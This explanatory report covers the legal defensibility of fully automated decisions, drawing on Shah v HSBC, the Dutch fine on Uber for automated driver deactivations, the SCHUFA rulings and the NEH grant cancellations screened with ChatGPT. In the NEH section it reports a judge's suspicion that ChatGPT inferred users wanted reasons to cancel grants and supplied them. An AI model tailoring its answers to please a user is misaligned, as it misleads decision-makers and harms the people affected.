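# Fully automated AI decisions in law, public safety and cybersecurity: legal defensibility and accountability

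## What a fully automated decision is and what it takes to defend one

A fully automated decision takes effect without a person first judging the individual case. For example, a bank's software may freeze an account, or a tax authority's software may pay a refund, and no one may look at the facts until someone complains. The software may apply a fixed rule written by a programmer, such as holding every transfer above a set sum to a listed country, or use a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Both kinds count as fully automated, but they differ in how well anyone can explain the result.

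Organisations have good reasons to automate. A large bank processes millions of transactions an hour, and its staff have a legal duty to report suspicions, as *Using artificial intelligence to keep criminal funds out of the financial system* notes. It was published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Staff could not read every transaction, and stolen money can be gone before an analyst opens the file. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection, faster service and higher productivity among the gains. A fixed rule also treats the same facts the same way every time. People make errors too, and *When machines judge without knowing*, an opinion piece by Patel and Weinbaum that is otherwise wary of automated judgement, concedes that many security breaches happen where alerts overwhelm staff. For a narrow,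 frequent task whose results the bank can measure, software may well make fewer mistakes than tired staff.

In 2024, full automation was rare in British finance. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of uses were fully autonomous, according to Tech Monitor's report on the survey. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The 2% and 93% can't be compared directly, because the first counts uses and the second counts firms, and "autonomy" can be very limited, but the surveys still show fairly clearly that AI in finance is becoming more autonomous.

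### Who has to act before an account freezes

A bank that wants to stop suspicious payments can give its staff four different places in the process.

| Arrangement | What happens at the bank | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Software scores a payment and freezes the account; no analyst has a part in it | The account freezes |
| Human on the loop | Software freezes the account by itself while an analyst watches and can intervene | The account freezes |
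| Human in the loop | Software flags the account; an analyst must approve the freeze before it takes effect | The account stays open |
| Nominal review | An analyst approves the freeze without the time, information or authority to judge it | The account stays open |

The right-hand column follows a distinction between two causal roles that Baum and Laux (2026) draw in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. If the bank replaces its approval button with a sixty-second window in which the analyst may veto a freeze, the analyst moves from the first role to the second. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind, although an older, widely used scale of automation levels puts the two designs one step apart. The difference matters when the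 analyst is at lunch, because the account would not be frozen under the button design but would be frozen without anyone looking at it under the window design.

It also matters when a person on the loop reviews decisions. An analyst who watches freezes as they happen can still help this customer. One who reads the log the next morning can only improve the system for later customers, and a manager who sets the thresholds in advance shapes all the decisions without seeing any. One on-the-loop system can therefore produce both kinds of decision. A freeze that the analyst examined and let stand involved some human judgement, and Baum and Laux give real weight to that choice not to intervene, since the analyst would have stopped a bad freeze. A freeze that passed while the analyst was busy elsewhere is, for that customer, fully automated. The bank can tell the two apart afterwards only if it records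 which freezes the analyst opened.

The causal test does not detect nominal review. An analyst whose sign-off is compulsory counts as a human in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine and the analyst lacks the capacity to refuse. Baum and Laux conclude that a prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. This bears on how to read both Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, on decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Article 14 of its AI Act, on effective oversight. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that overseers without training, competence or authority could even be worse than none, because they give the system false legitimacy.

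High volume can make human review nominal. In the mid-2000s, the HSBC office that handled money-laundering reports for the group's UK businesses received about 10,000 internal reports a year, or about forty each working day. Its manager had a team of one other manager and three clerks. These figures come from a lawsuit over decisions made by people, which shows what a bank needs from those people when a customer sues.

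### What the bank has to bring to court

In September 2006 Jayesh Shah told HSBC's private bank in London to transfer about $28.8 million. The bank delayed the payment for nearly two weeks and later delayed three more. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects money laundering must report it and wait for the authorities' consent, or risk committing a crime. Shah sued for more than $300 million. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), the High Court dismissed the claim over the payments without a trial. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that the bank had to prove it had suspected Shah and that a statement from its solicitor about unnamed suspicious employees was not enough. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that accepting such a statement would give every bank "carte blanche" to ignore its customers'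 instructions.

Defensibility is an organisation's ability to justify a decision to a court or regulator. To do this, a bank in HSBC's position needs legal authority to make the decision, reasons specific to the case, the evidence it used, proof that its process is reliable, and a witness whom the other side can question. How much each requirement matters depends on the law that governs the decision.

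**Legal authority.** The Act let HSBC hold the money because it *suspected* something, and suspicion is a state of mind. Shah argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program is not held by a human being and so falls outside the statute. Longmore rejected the argument on the facts, because HSBC's evidence was that at least three employees had suspected each transaction. He allowed that the position "may be less clear in theory", but found it "almost impossible to suppose" that a report could reach the authorities with no human input. That was a fair assumption in 2010. A bank whose software now flags, reports and freezes transactions by itself would have to argue that a computer-generated suspicion satisfies the statute, which the court did not have to decide.

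In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court also had to decide whose state of mind counted as the bank's. It chose that of Michael Wigley, the officer who decided whether to report. HSBC could produce no document appointing him, and his superior agreed that "technically" he did not hold the post. Mr Justice Supperstone accepted him anyway, because he had plainly done the job and everyone at the bank had treated him as the person who did it. If software replaced him, the bank would have to show which person or committee authorised the software to freeze accounts and on what terms, and that the law allows them to delegate that power.

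**Reasons for this case.** Wigley wrote no note of why he suspected Shah. Before the trial the bank listed nine factors, but Shah's barrister counted only three of them in the report to the authorities, and Wigley agreed that those three alone would probably not have made him suspicious. The bank won on this point because the judge believed his oral account of the rest. Software could do better because it can store the factors behind each freeze as it happens, provided that the bank keeps them and a person can read the factors the model uses. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) describes a new UK duty for contracts made from 28 April 2026. A provider closing a payment account must give the customer at least 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand why. A bare risk score would hardly meet this duty. The duty covers closures, not freezes, and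 has exceptions for suspected serious crime. In a money-laundering case the law may even forbid the bank to tell the customer anything at first, so the bank has to keep its reasons until a court asks for them.

**The evidence used.** Wigley could not remember whether he had looked at Shah's account history, and nothing showed that he had. At an earlier stage of the case, the Court of Appeal held that a bank must disclose enough to establish that it had the suspicion when it made its report, and that a bank that makes its own proof harder must bear the consequences (Clifford Chance, *Suspicious minds*, 2011). For an automated freeze, the equivalent evidence is the input data, the model version, the threshold in force and the output score. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a chain, from source data to action and effect,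 decision–action lineage. They insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are separate. A log that records only the execution shows little more than that an account was frozen. If the bank has since retrained the model without keeping a copy of the earlier version, it cannot repeat the calculation.

HSBC hardly had to prove that its process was reliable. English law required only an honest belief in a possibility that was "more than fanciful", not reasonable grounds for the suspicion, and Shah did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Wigley conceded that Shah's explanation for moving the money was true and that a conversation with the account manager would have told him so, but this made no difference because his suspicion had been honest. A court cannot look for honesty in a fraud model. A bank with nobody to vouch for the decision would probably have to defend the system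 instead, with test results, the rate of false positives (alerts that flag something harmless or someone innocent), and a record of who checked the system and when. That is more than HSBC had to prove, though it would arguably protect customers better.

Defending a decision can require a witness who can explain the suspicion behind it. Wigley gave evidence over six days. The judge found gaps in the paperwork and discrepancies in the detail, but called him "a patently honest witness" and accepted that he had suspected what he said he suspected. *We can go on together* (Ko and Thomson) reports that the $300 million action failed. The bank probably could not have won on its documents alone. When a decision is fully automated, an engineer can explain how a threshold works and a manager can explain why the bank chose the product, but neither can testify to having examined the account and found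 it worrying. An analyst who reviewed the decision only nominally can also testify, but may do the most damage to the bank's case if a barrister asks how many seconds each approval took.

### Three meanings of accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and bear its consequences. The word covers three relationships, which can occur separately.

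Civil liability concerns whether the injured person can make the organisation pay. In Shah's case, the judge read a term into the banking contract that let HSBC refuse a payment while it or its agent suspected money laundering. The loss therefore stayed with the customer, although both sides accepted that the money was not criminal. Longmore observed that a customer whose bank ignores an instruction has a strong claim on its face, and that the bank's defence depends on its suspicion. If a fully automated system refuses a payment and nobody suspects anything, the bank may have no defence and might have to bear the loss.

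A company must answer to its regulator even if no customer sues. The regulator can demand an explanation, order changes or impose a penalty, and it can examine the whole system, whereas a court usually sees one account. The standards for this oversight are still being introduced, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027.

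Responsibility inside the organisation means that a named person had the power to prevent the error and has to answer for it. British financial law tries to ensure this through the Senior Managers Regime, under which, as Addleshaw Goddard explain, regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. It is unsettled what counts as a reasonable step when software acts alone. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, found the regime robust when AI assists people but less so as AI takes on delegated and autonomous work, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. A parliamentary committee had already asked the FCA to issue guidance on this question by the end of 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* records. In the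 2024 survey, 84% of firms had a person or team accountable for their AI framework, but being accountable for a framework is different from deciding to freeze Mr Shah's account.

Nominal human review makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the argument that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the damage. Managers blame the reviewer, who had no real power to refuse and in turn blames the software.

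### Operational stability

A lawful decision can still bring a service down. Operational stability is a service's ability to keep running, and to recover quickly, when one of its automated parts makes an error. It depends largely on four properties of the decision.

A freeze imposed within a second stops a thief, but if the rule behind it is wrong, no one can notice before it takes effect. Patel and Weinbaum describe the same dilemma in cybersecurity, where an overly aggressive response locks out legitimate users and a slow one exposes their data.

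An error in an automated system can affect many people at once. A faulty threshold can freeze every account that crosses it before the first complaint arrives, rather than the one account an analyst would freeze by misreading a file.

Copies of one model also make the same mistakes, whereas forty analysts make different ones, some of which cancel out or are noticed by a colleague. A second check that runs on the same model will tend to approve the mistake. When several banks buy from one supplier, the error can spread between firms. According to Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the Mills Review concluded for this reason that regulators can no longer supervise firm by firm. Errors also become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated, according to a global industry survey discussed in Burges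 Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. Human systems also repeat mistakes when they follow a rule. Wigley said that the bank delayed Shah's third and fourth payments solely because it had reported the first two.

Reversibility is the easiest of the four to overestimate. A bank can unfreeze an account with one command, but it cannot undo what happened while it was frozen. The second payment HSBC held was $7,282.50 that Shah owed a former employee in Zimbabwe. Shah cancelled the instruction three days after giving it, but by his account that was too late. He said the former employee told the police that Shah was suspected of money laundering, officers searched Shah's home and office within the week, and the authorities then seized the investments that made up most of his $300 million claim.

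## Uber's drivers: accounts closed by software

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked drivers in Europe when it detected signs of fraud or when passengers rated them poorly. Uber can easily restore a driver's account, but the driver does not get back the fares missed in the meantime. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts important decisions about people made without human involvement. Uber is appealing.

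### A French complaint and a Dutch fine

More than 170 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the blocked accounts, the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The drivers had help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps platform workers obtain the data companies hold on them. Its statement, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019 instead.

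Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation for the whole EU. Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam, so the CNIL forwarded the complaint to the AP, which began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AP dealt with the complaint in parts, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. It did not decide on the blocked accounts until 17 August 2026, about six years after the complaint.

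The findings cover suspensions for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanent removals for persistently low ratings. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives examples of what Uber's systems classed as fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Both classifications involve a guess about the driver's intent. A driver who took a detour around a closed road could easily have explained this, but according to the AP, Uber's systems blocked drivers without warning and without anyone reviewing the case.

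The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP also accepted that Uber had since stopped. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own.

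The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The law caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The trade publication PPC Land calculates that the cap for Uber was roughly €1.78 billion, based on its 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and that the AP imposed a little under half the maximum.

### When Article 22 applies

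Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans a decision about a person only when it rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Automated processing includes fixed rules as well as trained models. Companies may otherwise score drivers and remove them. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) described the ban too broadly when it reported that EU privacy rules prohibit fully automated decision-making.

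A decision is *solely* automated in law when no human plays a real part in it. Merely symbolic involvement does not count, according to Zwenneblog (2022), a set of slides by a Leiden law professor. The slides draw on guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

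A *legal effect* changes a person's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, whether another effect is *similarly significant* depends on how strongly it affects the person's circumstances or choices, how long it lasts and whether it shuts the person out of something. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In Uber's case, the CNIL explains only that blocked drivers can no longer make rides or earn money. The significance of this effect is hard to dispute for a permanent removal but less obvious for a suspension of an hour or two, and Uber says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief. The appeal may have to settle how long a driver must be out of work before the effect is significant.

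Even a decision that meets all these conditions is lawful if it falls under one of three exceptions.

| Exception | What the company must show | Likely difficulty for a ride-hailing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | A human check might do the job as well |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests | The platform's own terms and conditions are not a law |
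| Explicit consent | The person agreed expressly and freely | A driver who must agree in order to work has little real choice |

The contract exception is the most promising for a platform. Uber could argue that it can't let a suspected fraudster keep charging passengers until an analyst reviews the case, and that a short block protects riders and honest drivers. This argument is serious for a temporary block, where speed matters, but much weaker for a permanent removal over ratings, which build up over weeks and leave plenty of time for a person to read them. Uber's claim that staff reviewed every permanent removal also weakens the argument, because if the claim is true, human review was evidently practical.

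A company that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must provide suitable protection. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. EU law therefore sometimes allows software to make a decision that a person reviews afterwards. Drivers need that review to happen quickly because they earn no fares while they wait.

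The company must also tell people in advance that it makes automated decisions, broadly how these work and what consequences they may have. A message announcing an account closure comes too late to meet this duty. The AP found that Uber had failed to meet it too.

### Reviewers whom a court found symbolic

Uber has long said that people review its decisions, and drivers had already challenged that claim in the Dutch civil courts. In October 2020, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, began legal action in Amsterdam for drivers from the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed.

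Drivers won an early case in February 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had removed a group of them by solely automated means. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the resulting order to take them back. The ruling proved little, because Uber had not defended the claim and the court ruled by default, so nobody examined the company's evidence about its checks. In a parallel case that Uber did defend, the same court accepted that people had been involved.

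The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments against Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the fraud findings before it removed the four drivers in the case. The court found that this review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. The translation is by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers.

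The court ruled as it did partly because Uber had sent the drivers a notice that accused them of fraud and told them their accounts were closed, without any personal contact (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Uber had also not shown what knowledge or qualifications the reviewers had, or how far they could influence the outcome. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* interprets the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement has to include.

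A reviewer's failure to speak to the driver does not by itself prove that the review lacked substance. Michael Wigley, the HSBC officer who reported Jayesh Shah, does not seem to have asked for Shah's side either, but he could tell the court what he had thought and why. Uber gave a general account of how its review team worked, which could not show what a reviewer had thought about any particular driver. A platform that wants to rely on its reviewers would need a record, for each driver, of who opened the file, what they saw, how long they spent on it and whether they ever overruled the system in similar cases.

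According to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court also found that the platforms made automated decisions when they assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and computed "fraud probability scores". The drivers were therefore entitled to learn the logic behind these decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information, and expects the rulings to have major consequences for the much-debated right to an explanation.

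Uber resisted giving those explanations, telling the court that more detail would expose trade secrets, which fraudsters could presumably use to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but the Court of Appeal held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the removal of two drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Personnel Today reported that the judge called the failure serious and said Uber might be withholding the information deliberately.

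### When a score counts as a decision, and what explanation is owed

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for the national courts, closed most of a gap in Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21). The gap concerned a common arrangement in which many organisations buy a score from another company and let their own staff make the final choice. They might hope that this keeps both companies outside Article 22, on the grounds that the supplier decides nothing and a person at the buyer makes the decision.

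SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain the score, it told her the score and outlined its methods in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody could give her a proper explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for a decision.

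In the same judgment, the Court treated Article 22, which gives a person the "right not to be subject to" such decisions, as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. Uber could therefore break the rule even if the driver never complained. The ruling settled an older dispute, in which some lawyers had read the article as a right that somebody has to invoke.

*SCHUFA* left open how strongly a recipient may draw on a score. A fraud analyst who sees a driver's score, reads the trip records and sometimes disagrees with the score is probably making their own decision. If the same analyst removed every driver above 0.9, the decision would in effect be automated, and a court could check the figures for this pattern. A very high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, because the model might be excellent, but the organisation would need other evidence that the analyst thought about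 each case.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data in that check. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

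For a driver, this might mean naming the trips that raised suspicion, giving the length of each detour and stating whether one fewer detour would have left the account open. The driver could then point to the road closure. Such an explanation also reveals less about the system than its source code would. If a company still objects that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the driver's.

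These rulings already affect cases outside ride-hailing. PPC Land reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

### Uber's defence and the appeal

Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. It says that it has never automated permanent removals, whereas the AP found that software alone permanently removed some drivers with persistently low ratings. The CNIL's summary refers to a complete absence of human intervention, which *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) treats as decisive. Records of individual removals should settle this factual dispute. If Uber can show that employees opened those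 files, the argument will turn, as it did in 2023, to whether their review was more than symbolic. Even if Uber succeeds completely on permanent removals, the temporary suspensions will remain at issue, and its published defence of those is mainly that they were short.

Uber also says it now provides human reviews, safeguards and a way to appeal, and that the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that the violations have ended. Ending them does not make the earlier conduct lawful, but it can affect the size of a fine.

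Uber's stronger argument is that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. For those drivers alone, the fine works out to about €6.5 million each. But the count of 126 covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who may be far more numerous. The AP has not published a total. The GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people an infringement affected and how much damage they suffered, so a court could well reduce the fine on this ground while upholding the finding.

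As of 8 October 2026, Uber had appealed and no court had made a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. The AP's decision is good evidence of how a leading regulator reads Article 22, but it is not yet settled law.

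None of the €825 million goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the association is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them. According to a document published by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch judiciary, a separate collective claim filed in 2026 by the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. Uber may be able to employ enough people to review account closures, but no staff could approve every fare and ride offer before it goes out. If the court agrees with the foundation, the company would therefore have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

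### Where the rule is moving

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are permitted. That alone would change little after *SCHUFA*. The more important change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove the objection in the table above that a human check might work as well. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That is probably true of the fraud suspensions, but Uber would still have had to show that they were necessary for the contract, inform the drivers and give them access to a person afterwards. The proposal had not become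 law when the AP announced its fine.

EU law on platform work is becoming stricter at the same time. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This requirement has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers temporary blocks. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A platform that wants to block an account for suspected fraud at night will need someone on duty who can judge the case.

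The AP is also trying to define what such a person must do. In draft guidance opened for consultation in March 2025, it argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. The law can't guarantee that reviewers with that authority will catch the errors, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The UK moved towards permitting automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with new Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. A decision still counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, even if someone nominally reviews it. But the general ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. In other cases an organisation may let software make a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision,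 lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention. A London driver whom software suspends over a detour can therefore demand that a person review the case, but usually can't object that nobody reviewed it before the account closed. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the rules could change again without a new Act.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2025, SB 7, that would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it was too broad and would burden even harmless tools. Another bill, SB 947, addressed dismissal by AI alone in 2026. From 1 January 2027, regulations from the state's privacy agency will apply to automated decisions about work, including suspension and dismissal. They require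 larger businesses to give notice before using such a system, to explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. A business is exempt from these duties if the decision is made by a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

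## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT, and Australia's Robodebt

Between 1 and 3 April 2025, scholars, museums and archives across the United States learned by email that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds their work, had cancelled their grants. In total, it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He had not drawn up the list of grants to cancel, written the notices or typed his signature, and he did not know that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons for the cancellations.

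On 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York declared the grant cancellations unlawful. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated two parts of the Constitution and that the officials behind them had no legal power to make them. The officials used ChatGPT to sort the grants but decided themselves which to cancel, so the decisions were not fully automated. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts with a fixed formula and no AI, came much closer to full automation.

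### How officials chose the grants

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who chose which grants to cancel, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump created within his executive office in January 2025 to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, grant-making or the humanities before. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), which the plaintiffs filed, Cavanaugh worked out his responsibilities partly from his manager's direction and partly from his own intuition.

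Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff therefore rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters.

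Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, the projects' websites or the assessments by the agency's expert reviewers. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the spreadsheet description thorough.

The answers included these:

- **A house in Albany.** A foundation wanted to restore the city's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT linked this to DEI because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture.
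- **Concert recordings.** The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise decaying tapes of Boston Pops broadcasts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT answered that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.
- **The plastics industry.** A historian was studying how the industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI", without giving any connection.

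McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. But the wording of the question may explain much of the result without any such inference. Almost any humanities project has some connection to culture or identity, which is enough if the question is whether it relates to them *at all*. A limit of 120 characters leaves no room to say that the connection is trivial.

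Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. About 1,477 grants were on the lists for cancellation. Only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, including projects on the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because it had marked them as DEI. DOGE cancelled the several hundred others, which it had not marked as DEI, because the previous administration had awarded them, so ChatGPT's answers can't account for those cancellations.

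### How the prompts reached the court

When scholarly associations and authors sued in May 2025, they did not know how the government had chosen which grants to cancel. In July, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds, but held that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. The government had to produce the documents behind the decision. It produced 27, none of which identified the selection criteria, the people who applied them or any use of AI.

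In December 2025 the judge ordered a wider search that included DOGE's own files. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96 as privileged. She ordered it to release those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The new material included a spreadsheet of more than 1,100 rows listing the project descriptions with ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs' lawyers could now question Fox under oath about individual rows, and he defended several of them.

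This evidence changed the outcome on DOGE's authority. The plaintiffs had been failing to establish that claim, and now they won it without a trial. In the Shah case, HSBC had to rely on an officer's memory, but Fox's spreadsheet preserved a reason for each grant he put through ChatGPT, in the words he had used at the time. An organisation that has a chatbot write its reasons may keep a fuller record than one that leaves this to staff, and that record will help its opponents if the reasons are bad.

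Other records had disappeared because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused because they had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence, and because they had won without it. She wrote that the existing record was "damning enough".

The plaintiffs posted videos of four officials' depositions on YouTube, and the government asked the court to have them removed. The judge first ordered the plaintiffs to take the videos down, but on 23 March 2026 she allowed them to publish the videos again. One of her reasons was that public officials have less claim to privacy over what they do in office, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

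### The authorised official must actually decide

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must consult a council of 26 private citizens. Panels of experts and agency staff assess each application before it reaches the council and chairperson. The rules on cancelling a grant are less detailed, but McMahon found that they too leave the decision to the agency and its chairperson. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of cancellations in about twenty years at NEH, and the ones he could describe involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

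No statute gave DOGE power over these grants. The president had ordered agency heads to review grants in consultation with DOGE, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. The judge held that the president's orders could not have given DOGE more power anyway, because a president can't use an executive order to create authority that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted.

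The government's best answer was that McDonald had made the decisions on DOGE's advice, and he testified that he "was the final decider". Emails from the time contradicted him. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that it was "your decision" whether to stop the funding. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. Fox had already written that pressure was coming "from the top" and that McDonald should say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Fox then sent the notices himself from an email account outside the agency.

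McDonald's testimony about the grants weakened the government's case further. When lawyers showed him examples from the list, he agreed that some of the rationales did not support cancellation. He could not say why DOGE had kept one project and cancelled another like it. McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf" and concluded that he had not made the choices, because he could not explain them.

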